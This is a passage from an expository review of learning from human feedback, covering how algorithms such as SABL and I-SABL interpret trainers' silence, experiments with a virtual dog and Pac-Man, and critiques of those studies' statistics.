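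The researchers also discarded paid sessions in which the dog never reached 50% accuracy. Some of those dogs ran on an algorithm that ignored silence, so they learned little from a trainer who did nothing after mistakes. This cutoff could therefore have removed more reward-focused sessions than balanced ones.

### Experience, appearance and a cry

Loftin and colleagues asked each volunteer to rate their dog-training experience on a four-point scale from "None" to "I am an Expert". In study 1, people with more experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The pattern was weaker in study 2, which had hardly any beginners to compare with.

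It's hard to say whether experience itself made the difference. People who join a Facebook group about positive reinforcement have probably already decided against punishment, so the result may reflect the kind of training these volunteers believed in more than how much experience they had.

The researchers also expected people to be less willing to punish a dog than a robot, a snake or an abstract arrow. They kept the task the same and changed the pictures. For example, the robot chased batteries and the snake chased birds.

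| Learner's appearance | Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 178 | 85% | 14% |
| Robot | 213 | 88% | 10% |
| Snake | 76 | 84% | 9% |
| Arrow | 52 | 83% | 12% |

The differences are small, and neither of the two comparisons tested was statistically significant. For the dog versus the robot, p was above 0.21. For the snake versus the arrow, the reported value was p = 0.10, which is surprisingly low for two such similar rows. The number of participants in these sessions is unclear, because the journal article lists 444 for the three studies and the earlier report lists 211.

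Loftin and colleagues noticed that among people who had never trained dogs, the reward-focused strategy seemed more common with the dog than with the robot. They suggest that sympathy for the dog made people reluctant to punish it, but they describe the evidence as weak.

Later studies changed what trainers saw or heard. In some, the screen showed what percentage of the dog's policy was correct. In others, the dog cried out when the trainer punished it.

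| Condition | Bonus | Sessions | Reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dog | $0.25 | 178 | 14% |
| Accuracy on screen | $0.25 | 38 | 8% |
| Audible cry | $0.25 | 25 | 24% |
| Plain dog | $0.75 | 52 | 10% |
| Accuracy on screen | $0.75 | 48 | 15% |
| Audible cry | $0.75 | 46 | 24% |

Loftin and colleagues' own tests don't support their conclusions that these conditions influenced strategy and that both the accuracy display and the cry made people more likely to be reward-focused. The display and the cry did not differ significantly at the lower bonus (p = 0.25), nor did the three conditions at the higher one (p = 0.35). The claim about the display is especially doubtful, because the share of reward-focused people with the display was lower than with the plain dog at one bonus and higher at the other.

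The evidence that the cry had an effect is stronger. In the two studies with a cry, 17 of 71 sessions were reward-focused (24%), compared with 30 of 230 for the plain dog (13%). The difference is worth following up, but the same person could contribute several sessions, and the researchers couldn't tell which participants had their speakers on. If the effect is real, giving a robot a pitiful voice will lead people to punish it less, so it will have to learn about more of its mistakes from a lack of feedback.

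### Wrong keys and late presses

Loftin and colleagues estimated the error rate ε from explicit feedback alone, counting rewards for wrong moves and punishments for right ones, because errors can't be seen when the trainer stays silent. It averaged 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 in the paid study with the dog and the robot. At the first rate, a reward is about 11 times as likely after a correct move as after an incorrect one, and at the second, about 28 times as likely.

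Some of this was clumsiness. One participant reported "hitting the wrong buttons", and another had trouble with timing. A new rat appeared every two seconds, so a late press could land on the next move, and the model would then count a correct judgement of one move as a misjudgement of another. The discarded sessions may also partly explain the lower rate among paid workers, because a trainer who often pressed the wrong key was less likely to get a dog to 50% accuracy.

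### Silences that change their meaning

To see whether trainers changed strategy, Loftin and colleagues split each session at its midpoint and classified the halves separately. In volunteer study 1, the strategy was the same in both halves of 122 of 144 sessions (84.7%). The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, in 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused (15.6% of those sessions and 6.9% of all sessions). In study 2, the strategy stayed the same in 76 of 83 sessions (92%) and changed from reward-focused to balanced in only two.

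The researchers suggest that these trainers were protecting what the dog had learned. Once the dog was mostly right, they punished its remaining mistakes instead of ignoring them. If a trainer goes from μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9 to 0.1 for both, the likelihood ratio of her silence rises from 0.11 to 1, leaving misjudgements aside. A learner that still treats silence as a sign of a mistake will then count it as evidence against a correct move whenever she forgets to press a key.

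Splitting sessions in half is crude. It can miss a change early or late in a session, and it misses any change that doesn't move μ⁺ or μ⁻ across 0.5. A dog that has nearly learned the task also makes few mistakes, so the estimate of μ⁻ in the second half may depend on a few moves.

Participants' written accounts afterwards show changes in strategy that the labels can hide. One participant began by rewarding every correct move and ignoring mistakes. As the dog improved, this person "implemented random reward for correct responses and continued to ignore incorrect responses". The strategy may have stayed reward-focused, but silence became much weaker evidence of a mistake. If the random rewards came half the time, the likelihood ratio rose from 0 to 0.5. By then the dog was also making fewer mistakes. If it was right 90% of the time, an unrewarded move still had an 82% chance of being correct.

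Another participant "allowed for mistakes in the beginning", gave up to five rewards for each success, and introduced punishment once the dog had "learned" the task. At first, this person's silence meant a mistake. Later, the participant punished mistakes, so silence was at worst neutral, and it would have meant approval if rewards had also become rare. Repeating a reward may have had no extra effect, because the algorithms that used this model counted only the last key press after each move.

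MacGlashan and colleagues' slider experiment with a virtual dog gave more direct evidence that people judge a move partly by what the learner did before. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people spent more time teaching robots that made errors and gave more detailed feedback on particular parts of their movements. A trainer can therefore stay silent more or less often because the learner has changed, without having decided to teach differently.

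### When most steps get no feedback

The rat task is suited to feedback on every move, but few tasks outside the laboratory are. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 paid workers train a virtual dog to carry out commands in a simulated house, such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. The task is sequential, meaning that each step changes the situation that follows. The dog could plan a route to a goal, but it had to learn from feedback which goal the command meant.

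The strategies were almost the reverse of those in the rat task. Of 307 classified cases, 249 (81%) were inactive, 42 punishment-focused, 11 reward-focused and only 5 balanced. (The breakdown of the same results by the dog's speed and step size totals 352 cases, 82% of them inactive.) Even so, the dog learned the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks.

Peng and colleagues point out that the dog often behaved correctly without any feedback, so people had little reason to give any. The tutorial had also told them that punishment could mean the dog should consider a different task, so one punishment might be enough to redirect it. The classification also counts steps, so someone who watches the dog walk ten steps to the right room and then rewards it once is counted as silent for 90% of the walk.

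An inactive trainer's silence can still provide information. Suppose she gives no feedback on 99% of correct steps and 60% of incorrect ones. She is labeled "inactive" because both figures are above one-half, but her silence is 1.65 times as likely after a correct step as after an incorrect one. If her decisions to respond are independent, five silent steps in a row are 12 times as likely when the dog is on the right route as when it is on a wrong one.

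The dog's speed may have affected trainers' patience. It took large or small steps at a fast or slow pace. Peng and colleagues had expected slow dogs to get more punishment, and punishment-focused training did make up 20% of cases at the slow pace and 9% at the fast one. The mix of strategies differed significantly across the four combinations of step size and pace. But small, fast steps produced as many punishment-focused cases as small, slow ones (16 each), so pace can't be the only influence.

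Changes of strategy were also common, with 26 of the 30 workers changing at least once, either during a task or between tasks. Peng and colleagues found that feedback declined in 70.4% of the 54 tasks that people trained more than once. Strategies changed in 21 of these tasks, and 71% of the changes were from reward-focused or punishment-focused to inactive. In 90% of the cases where a punishment-focused trainer became inactive, the dog had already carried out the command.

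Peng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from training the dog to testing it. Someone who is testing the dog still watches and will probably intervene if it goes wrong, so their silence suggests that it is doing well. But Peng and colleagues also expected people to tire of giving feedback, and a tired trainer may stay silent even when the dog makes mistakes. The counts alone don't show whether trainers were testing or tired, but testing is more plausible because the dog had already succeeded in most of these cases.

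### Different verdicts on the same failure

In the rat task, anyone can see whether a move is right or wrong, but in many tasks people disagree about how bad a failure is. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set (*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, 2025). Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards form a set if, for each of these four features, they are all the same or all different. The robot picked three cards at a time from a board of 12 that contained only one set, until it found that set.

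A wrong choice can be partly right by including one or two of the three cards in the solution, or by satisfying the rule for some of the features. The robot followed a prepared script that varied the two separately. People gave successes an average score of 9.87 and failures 4.20, but they disagreed about which failures deserved more. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores and found that nine people gave credit only for the right cards, seven only for the features, and 20 for both.

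These differences had large effects in simulation. The researchers used each person's formula, rather than the scores that person actually gave, to label millions of smaller boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of labels. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set between 3.2% and 100% of the time, averaging 62.9%. People who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before did not produce significantly better networks. The range may be wide partly because a network can check the features by looking only at the three chosen cards, but has to find the solution before it can count how many of those cards are correct.

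Everyone had to enter a score after each attempt, so the study contains no silence. If the same people had only a reward key, someone who gives credit for cards might press it after a choice with two of the right cards and none of the features, while someone who gives credit for features would do nothing. The model with ε, μ⁺ and μ⁻ does not represent partly correct actions, so it would treat the reward as a misjudgement. A more specific question might reduce such disagreements. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, asked people what percentage of a task a robot had completed, and found that this kind of feedback is likely to be more consistent from person to person.

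People can also disagree when there are several correct ways to do something. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues had ten graduate students give feedback to a program that could cross a grid by two equally short routes, one of which ran beside pits. Six preferred the safer route and four had no preference. The researchers then simulated trainers who gave feedback along one chosen route and were silent elsewhere. Silence from such a trainer can mean that the learner has left her preferred route, even if its action was good.

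A trainer who gives no reward or punishment may also be planning to teach in some other way. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people decide whether to instruct or evaluate a robot based on its recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people with a limited budget for teaching a simulated arm tended to evaluate it earlier and demonstrate later. If the learner records only evaluations, a trainer who switches to demonstrating will seem to have stopped teaching.

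In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 participants videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked them to write how they would help. Some of the 204 answers described deliberately doing nothing, which Hilpert and colleagues count as a teaching signal in its own right. People might hold back to let the robot explore, to test whether it could manage alone, or because it had mastered the task, while others had run out of ideas.

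These were answers about imagined teaching, and one researcher did the main coding, so they can't show how common each reason is. But what a learner should infer from silence depends on the reason for it. A satisfied teacher goes quiet after successes, while one who has given up goes quiet after failures. One who wants the robot to explore may stay quiet after both, so the robot can't tell from her silence whether it succeeded.

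## SABL and I-SABL: working out what silence means

A learner that knows how often its trainer stays silent after correct and after incorrect actions can learn from silence as well as from explicit feedback. Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea and tested both with the people who trained the virtual dog. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) needs to know the trainer's habits in advance, while I-SABL (inferring SABL) estimates them during training. Both use the model from the previous section, in which a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she judged it correct and μ⁻ if she judged it incorrect.

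### One step of SABL

SABL keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry is the probability that this action is the correct one in that situation. With four actions, every entry starts at 25%. A step then goes as follows:

1. SABL finds the row for the current situation and takes the action with the highest probability.
2. It waits for the trainer to respond, or for the step to end without a response.
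3. For each of the four actions, it calculates how probable the trainer's response would be if that action were the correct one.
4. It multiplies each entry in the row by that probability and rescales the row so that it adds up to 100%.

If the trainer presses several keys after one action, only the last one counts, so she can correct a mistake. SABL doesn't need to store past steps, because the table contains everything it has learned from them. It also doesn't choose actions at random to explore. Instead, an action that goes badly loses probability until another becomes more probable.

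Suppose the dog runs up and its trainer does nothing. She is reward-focused, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, so she is silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of incorrect ones.

| Action | Probability before | Probability of silence if this is the correct action | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (tried) | 25% | 0.14 | 0.035 | 5% |
| Down | 25% | 0.86 | 0.215 | 32% |
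| Left | 25% | 0.86 | 0.215 | 32% |
| Right | 25% | 0.86 | 0.215 | 32% |

The last three rows have 0.86 because running up was a mistake if the correct action is down, left or right. One silence cuts the probability that up is correct from 25% to about 5%. With the mirror-image trainer (μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.1), the two silence probabilities swap, and the same silence raises that probability from 25% to about 67%.

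The next time a rat comes from the same point, the dog tries down and again hears nothing. Up and down are now at 7% each, and left and right at 43% each. The dog then tries left and gets a reward, which raises left to about 93%.

A learner that ignored silence would have been at 86% after the same reward, which isn't much worse. The silences matter more for how soon the dog reaches the right action. If it ignores them, its four entries stay equal, so the table gives it no reason to avoid running up a second or third time.

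### How much one silence is worth

With ε = 0.05, as before, a reward is 19 to 1 evidence for an action and a punishment is 19 to 1 evidence against it. Starting from 25%, a single reward raises an action's probability to 86% and a single punishment lowers it to under 2%. A silence from the reward-focused trainer is weaker evidence than a punishment, at about 6 to 1 against the action. Because likelihood ratios multiply, five of her silences are slightly stronger evidence than three punishments.

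Silence can be as strong evidence as explicit feedback. If μ⁺ is 0, the trainer rewards every move she judges correct, so her silence means she judged the move incorrect. Her judgement may be wrong, but that is just as likely when she punishes a move, so her silence also counts 19 to 1 against the move. The size of μ⁻ doesn't matter, as long as it isn't 0, because it only affects how often she is silent. Similarly, if μ⁻ is 0, silence is as strong evidence for the move as a reward.

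Even a balanced trainer's silences can be this strong. If she rewards every move she thinks is right and punishes 80% of those she thinks are wrong, each of her rare silences amounts to a punishment. Loftin and colleagues similarly suggest that their algorithms could help with balanced trainers who lean slightly one way.

### Assuming the wrong trainer

The strategy that SABL assumes matters only when the trainer is silent, but then it can matter a great deal.

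Suppose the trainer is reward-focused, but SABL has the settings for a punishment-focused one. The dog runs up, which is wrong, and the trainer says nothing. SABL raises "up" from 25% to 67%, so the dog runs up again. The figure rises to 93% after a second silence and 99% after a third.

The trainer punishes only about one incorrect move in ten, which is too few to undo this. Each punishment divides the odds in favour of "up" by 19, but the nine or so silences between punishments multiply those odds by about 12 million. The uninstructed children who heard only "right" made the same mistake when they took silence to mean "right".

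We can avoid this problem by assuming a balanced trainer, meaning that μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal. Silence then multiplies every entry by the same number, which rescaling cancels out.

### How I-SABL infers the strategy

A designer seldom knows in advance which kind of trainer a learner will get. But once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some situations, the learner can infer this by comparing how often the trainer was silent after correct and incorrect actions. I-SABL does this for all situations at once, even though the correct action isn't certain in any of them.

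Formally, it looks for the policy that makes the whole history of actions and responses most probable, averaged over every possible strategy. Before training starts, it treats all pairs of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Checking every policy would take too long. With 12 rat positions and four actions, there are 4¹², or nearly 17 million, policies. I-SABL therefore uses expectation maximisation, a standard method for problems in which some of the quantities are hidden. It starts from a random policy and repeats two steps until the policy stops changing:

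- *Expectation:* assume that the current policy is correct, and calculate how well each pair of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the trainer's responses. Pairs that explain them better get more weight.
- *Maximisation:* find the policy with the highest average log-likelihood, using those weights.

Suppose action a is the correct one in a given situation. Every reward the trainer gave for a then had probability (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺), and every reward for another action had probability ε(1 − μ⁺). We can simplify the second step by dividing each of these probabilities by ε(1 − μ⁺), which doesn't affect the choice because it is the same whichever action is correct. This leaves a factor of (1 − ε)/ε for each reward that followed a.

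The same reasoning leaves a factor of ε/(1 − ε) for each punishment that followed a. For each silence it leaves the likelihood ratio of silence, here called L:

L = [(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻] ÷ [εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻]

Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. The average over strategies then gives each action a score:

score of a = α × (rewards for a − punishments for a) + β × (silences after a)

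Here α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and β is the weighted average of ln L over all strategies. The published version multiplies both by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking. I-SABL picks the action with the highest score in each situation, so it compares 48 scores, four for each of the 12 situations, instead of 17 million policies.

With ε = 0.05, α is about 2.9. If the history clearly fits the reward-focused trainer above, β is about −1.8. An action followed by two silences then scores −3.6, which is worse than the −2.9 for an action with a single punishment. If the history fits a punishment-focused trainer with an equally strong bias, β is +1.8 and the two silences count in the action's favour. β is close to 0 when the history fits both kinds of trainer about equally well or suggests a balanced one. Its magnitude can't exceed α, so a single silence never outweighs a key press.

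### Why silence alone isn't enough

Suppose the trainer has never pressed a key. She could be reward-focused and have seen only mistakes, or punishment-focused and have seen only correct moves. Both explanations fit equally well, because swapping μ⁺ with μ⁻ and "correct" with "incorrect" leaves the model's probability of silence unchanged. Silences alone therefore can't determine the sign of β, however many there are.

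A new learner could reason that most of its guesses are wrong, so silence after them probably means "wrong". That may be a sensible inference, but it relies on an assumption about the learner rather than evidence about the trainer. I-SABL unintentionally makes a similar inference. Its random starting policy has only a one-in-four chance of including the tried action, and after a single silence, expectation maximisation settles on whichever explanation agrees with that policy.

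Explicit feedback resolves the ambiguity because its meaning doesn't depend on the trainer's strategy. A reward is also evidence about that strategy, since a trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1 gives rewards nine times as often as one with μ⁺ = 0.9. But a reward can't distinguish a reward-focused trainer from a balanced one, because the learner needs to know how the trainer responds to mistakes to tell them apart.

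A learner can infer a trainer's strategy from very little feedback if the possible strategies are few and distinct. Suppose there are only three possible trainers, all with ε = 0.05. One is balanced (μ⁺ and μ⁻ are both 0.1), one is reward-focused, and one is punishment-focused, with the reward-focused trainer's μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped. In one situation, the dog runs up and hears nothing, then runs left and gets a reward. Bayes' theorem gives an 87% chance that the trainer is reward-focused, 11% that she is balanced and 2% that she is punishment-focused. If the dog then tries an action in a completely new situation and hears nothing, the probability that the action is correct drops from 25% to 6%, nearly as low as if the dog had known the strategy from the start.

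I-SABL needs more evidence than this when μ⁺ and μ⁻ could take any value. It should do no better than SABL at first, but outperform it later.

### Two rivals that use numbers

Loftin and colleagues wrote two simple learners that treat feedback as a number, M−0 and M+0, to compare with their own algorithms. Both record a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, average these values for each action in each situation, and take the action with the highest average. An untried action has a value of 0. M−0 skips steps without feedback, as TAMER usually does, and M+0 averages them in as zeros, as Cobot did.

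M+0 could use knowledge of the trainer's strategy by giving silence a value other than 0, such as +0.5 for a punishment-focused trainer. Loftin and colleagues considered this but didn't test it, because averaging would still cause trouble. Repeated evidence should make a learner more certain, but an average only moves towards the value of the most frequent feedback. An action with one reward has an average of 1, but three approving silences would lower it to about 0.63, so another action might overtake it. In SABL, each of those silences would raise the probability that the action is correct.

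### What happened with human trainers

The volunteers who taught the virtual dog to chase rats were also testing these algorithms. Each dog a person trained ran on a different algorithm, in random order, and the person didn't know which. The first study compared SABL with M−0 and M+0, and the second compared I-SABL with SABL.

| Study | Algorithm | What it did with silence | Sessions that reached a fully correct policy |
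|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | Ignored it | 53% |
| 1 | M−0 | Ignored it | 17% |
| 1 | M+0 | Counted it as 0 | 19% |
| 2 | I-SABL | Inferred its meaning | 50% |
| 2 | SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | Ignored it | 23% |

SABL's lead in the first study is large and statistically significant. It also needed significantly fewer steps than M−0 and M+0 to get 75% and 100% of the situations right. Loftin and colleagues had set both μ⁺ and μ⁻ to 0.1, so SABL ignored every silent step, as M−0 did. Its advantage over M−0 must therefore have come from how the two handled key presses, not from learning from silence.

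One likely reason is that M−0 and M+0 added up all the presses after a move, while SABL used only the last. If a trainer mistakenly pressed "reward" three times after a wrong move, M−0 would give that move a value of 3. She would then have to punish the move three separate times, with one press each, to return its value to 0. With SABL, one punishment would cancel the mistake. The first study supports treating feedback as a series of messages, or perhaps counting only one press per move, but it doesn't show whether the dog can learn anything when the trainer is silent.

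The second study does test that, because both learners interpret explicit feedback in the same way and only I-SABL uses silence. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy about twice as often, and in significantly fewer steps (p = 0.01). The two did not differ significantly in how fast they got half or three-quarters of the situations right. One would expect this if I-SABL first had to infer the trainer's strategy from explicit feedback.

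SABL's own results support the same conclusion. With the same settings, SABL fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the second study's larger share of dog trainers, who were more often reward-focused. A learner that ignores silence gets little information from such a trainer until it happens to take the correct action. The participants also differed between the studies in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the direct comparison.

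#### Who stayed to the end

Many people dropped out. In the first study, 71 of 126 people finished training at least one dog, and in the second, 26 of 43 did. (These add up to 97, although the journal article gives a total of 105.) Loftin and colleagues report that only 51 people in the first study and 18 in the second finished at least two dogs, the minimum for comparing two algorithms with the same trainer.

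A session counted only if the trainer pressed a button to say that training was over, so anyone who closed the window in frustration was left out. If the worse algorithms frustrated more people, their worst sessions are missing, and the true differences between algorithms could be larger than reported. But the people who stayed may have been unusually patient or consistent, which would help any learner that has to infer their habits.

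The reported tests also overstate the evidence because they treat sessions as independent, even though the second study had 83 sessions, about three for every person who finished one. A few trainers with a strongly reward-focused style could account for much of I-SABL's advantage. The result is promising, but it comes from one small study of people unusually experienced with dogs.

The comparison also lacks a learner that assumes every trainer is reward-focused. Few volunteers were punishment-focused, so such a learner would seldom have reversed the meaning of silence, and it might have done as well as I-SABL without inferring anything. The second study shows that using silence helped these learners, but not that they needed to infer the trainer's strategy to do so.

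### Simulated trainers

Simulated trainers allow a fairer test of inference, because their strategies are known exactly. In one set of experiments, Loftin and colleagues compared I-SABL with SABL on tasks like the rat task, with 2 to 20 situations and 2 to 4 actions. They varied μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 0.8 and set ε to 0.2. The learners acted at random while tracking the policy they estimated to be most likely. I-SABL did about as well as SABL when μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, and its advantage grew as the two values moved further apart.

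The other experiments used a sequential task. The learner moved about a grid of 15 by 15 cells, with 48 possible goals and two types of obstacle. The trainer might want it to avoid either type, both or neither, which makes 48 × 4 = 192 possible tasks. The researchers calculated the best policy for each task in advance, so SABL had to work out which of the 192 policies the trainer had in mind, rather than what to do in each of the 225 cells. A single response could count against many goals at once, since a reward for moving left is evidence against every goal to the right.

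In this experiment, I-SABL considered only three strategies, the same three as in the example above. The table shows how many steps each learner needed, on average, before the right task became the most probable one:

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 | 68.7 | 76.2 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 46.7 | 152.8 | 190.9 |
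| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67.3 | 65.0 | Usually failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 65.6 | Usually failed | 51.3 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the number of steps with a reward-focused or punishment-focused trainer. In both columns, the 95% confidence intervals for I-SABL and for SABL assuming a balanced trainer are far apart. Interpreting silence backwards was much worse, because the learner failed to find the right task in most runs.

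With a balanced trainer, a wrong assumption did less damage because she was silent after only one move in ten. Loftin and colleagues say that learners with wrong assumptions were not significantly worse here than those with the right one. But they needed over 40% more steps, and the confidence intervals are wide (67.3 ± 21.1 against 46.7 ± 9.3), so the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference. It may also have been too small to support the claim that I-SABL performs almost as well without being given the trainer's strategy in advance. With a punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed 76.2 steps and SABL with the right assumption needed only 51.3, though the intervals overlap.

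Counting key presses gives a different result from counting steps. I-SABL needed an average of 54.1 rewards and punishments from the reward-focused trainer but only 14.8 from the punishment-focused one. As the learner improves, a punishment-focused trainer gives less and less feedback, and a learner that can interpret her silence keeps getting evidence that its actions are right. Punishing mistakes and otherwise doing nothing would be the best of the three strategies for training a robot with as little effort as possible, provided the robot can interpret the silence. Hardly any of the people who trained the dog to chase rats used this strategy.

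The simulated trainers followed the same model of feedback that SABL and I-SABL use, so the results show how well the algorithms work when the model is right. The three strategies were also easy to tell apart. Loftin and colleagues left out the inactive strategy because it had been rare in the rat task, but it was by far the most common among trainers in the simulated house. I-SABL with only these three strategies could not have described most of those trainers well.

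### Late rewards and fading ones

People respond more slowly and less consistently than the model assumes. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person's response always lags behind the action. SABL and I-SABL make no allowance for this delay, so they can credit a late reward to the wrong move. Late key presses do more harm to a learner that uses silence, because it also records silence after the correct move and, with a reward-focused trainer, counts that silence against the move. On a robot that moves 30 times a second, like the TurtleBot, nearly every reward would come too late for the move that earned it.

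Trainers also change how they give feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues recommend that trainers gradually reduce their rewards for an action as the learner adopts it. A version of SABL with fixed reward-focused settings would treat the missing rewards as criticism. With the numbers used above, an action that had earned five rewards would rank below an untried one after nine silences.

I-SABL would keep favoring the correct action for longer, because it recalculates β from the whole history. Suppose it has received five rewards for the correct action in every situation, and then five silences. It then estimates that this trainer is silent after about half of the correct moves. The weight of each silence shrinks from about −1.8 to about −0.5, so the correct action stays well ahead.

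But I-SABL gives old steps as much weight as new ones. If the trainer has switched to punishing mistakes and ignoring correct moves, her silence now means approval, but the β that I-SABL calculates is an average of her old and new habits, so it could take a long time to change sign. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover changes of strategy and trainers whose feedback means different things in different parts of a task, but they didn't build either extension.

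The tasks were also small. In the rat task, the algorithms kept a separate entry for every action in every situation, and in the grid, they relied on a complete list of possible tasks. Neither is practical for a robot with a camera, which almost never sees exactly the same picture twice. Loftin and colleagues proposed, but did not test, training a neural network to find the policy that makes the trainer's responses most probable, which would let the learner generalise from one situation to similar ones.

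### Later work

In the clearest follow-up work, the same group ran experiments in the simulated house with a version of SABL that infers the trainer's goal. The algorithm uses the wording of a command, such as "take the blue chair to the yellow room", to give each possible goal a starting probability, which it then updates using the trainer's feedback. What the dog learns about the goal also improves its understanding of the words. After training on seven commands, it correctly interpreted "take the purple chair to the green room", although none of the seven had mentioned a purple chair or taking anything to a green room.

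Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, let the dog change its pace. It moved slowly when it was unsure what to do and quickly when it was confident. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs,

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that action a is the best one. H is 0 if the dog is certain and about 1.4 if four actions are equally likely. In a study with 60 participants, the changing pace drew more explicit feedback where the dog was uncertain, and this dog did better on several measures than dogs that moved at a constant speed.

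Peng and colleagues slowed the dog down at uncertain steps to get more explicit feedback, but this should also make silence more informative. If the dog pauses and the trainer still does nothing, she probably had time to react and chose not to. On a fast step, she may have been too slow to respond. A learner would therefore do better to estimate μ⁺ and μ⁻ separately for slow and fast steps than to use a single pair for all steps.

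Up to 2026, it is hard to find a later algorithm from outside this group that estimates when a particular trainer stays silent and uses the estimate to interpret her silence. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues still listed inferring a trainer's type of feedback and adapting to it in real time as a possible research direction. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi likewise considered it unclear how to design efficient methods that adapt to different types of user. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2019 method by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues that addresses one cause of silence by allowing for trainers who may not be paying attention.

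More recent work on "implicit feedback" is mostly about other signals, so a successor may exist under another name. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) uses "implicit" for methods based on language, facial expressions and gestures. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) combines explicit feedback with people's non-verbal behaviour.

Most of the brain-signal learners in the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* give the absence of an error signal a fixed meaning. Some could instead use I-SABL's approach and estimate that meaning from their own history. Once enough detected errors had ruled out the other actions in a situation, the learner could count how often the detector found no error after the remaining action.

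## Pac-Man teachers told how their silence will be read

I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means from her behavior so far. It might be simpler to tell the trainer how the program will interpret her silence, so that she can stay silent at the right moments. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, with 26 people who judged moves in the video game *Pac-Man*. They tested two versions of the instructions. Neither made people's feedback more useful, and one made it clearly worse.

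In another of their results, the program learned faster when it counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told the teachers that silence would count as disapproval. This seems to favour interpreting silence the same way for every teacher, but it may have had more to do with the moves people were judging than with what they meant by saying nothing.

### A judgement of the action

In *Pac-Man*, a yellow figure eats pellets in a maze while a ghost roams. In this version, eating a pellet earned 10 points, eating them all earned 500, dying lost 500, and each step lost 1. The learner could therefore learn from the score alone, and people's judgements supplemented it.

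The learner uses the teacher's judgements through policy shaping, a method introduced in *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013). It treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action was good in that situation, rather than turning it into extra points. A single number, C, gives the probability that a judgement is correct. C is 1 for a flawless teacher and 0.5 for one who presses keys at random. It corresponds to 1 − ε in SABL's model.

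Suppose an action has received p positive and n negative judgements. If the action is good, these judgements have probability Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ, and if it is bad, (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ. The learner starts from even odds and applies Bayes' theorem. After cancelling what the two expressions share, only the difference Δ = p − n matters:

probability that the action is good = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With no judgements, Δ is 0 and the probability is 50%. As in SABL, each key press multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed amount, here C ÷ (1 − C).

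The learner also uses Q-learning to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring, and turns these estimates into a probability of choosing each action. Policy shaping multiplies this probability by the one from the judgements, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If C is close to 0.5, the judgements barely change the learner's behaviour.

There are two versions of the method. Griffith and colleagues assumed that the teacher has one best action in mind, so that "right" for one action also counts against the others. Cederborg and colleagues let several actions be good and judged each separately. Here is what happens to the move "left" if the learner would otherwise choose each of four moves 25% of the time and C is 0.7:

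| Judgements of "left" | Chance of choosing it, if several moves can be good | Chance of choosing it, if only one can be good |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive | 36% | 64% |
| One positive | 32% | 44% |
| None | 25% | 25% |
| One negative | 17% | 13% |
| Two negative | 9% | 6% |

In the middle column, even a move that is certainly good counts only twice as much as an unjudged one, so praise can't raise "left" above 40%, but enough criticism can bring it close to zero. Undeserved criticism can therefore harm this kind of learner's performance more than missing praise can.

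### Why the original method ignored silence

Griffith and colleagues left silent steps out of Δ. They tested the method on simulated teachers who responded to each action with a fixed probability, L, whether the action was right or wrong. Silence from such a teacher has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ignoring it is correct, and the simulations couldn't have shown any harm from doing so.

In experiments by Griffith and colleagues, learners gained little from a mostly silent teacher. The researchers measured the gain in reward over a learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With correct feedback after every action, policy shaping gained 0.77 in a small *Pac-Man* game and 0.45 in *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road. The best of three other methods gained 0.58 and 0.16, respectively. When only one action in ten got feedback, policy shaping gained almost nothing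 (−0.01 in *Pac-Man* and 0.02 in *Frogger*). The other methods did even worse in *Pac-Man*, earning less reward than the learner without feedback.

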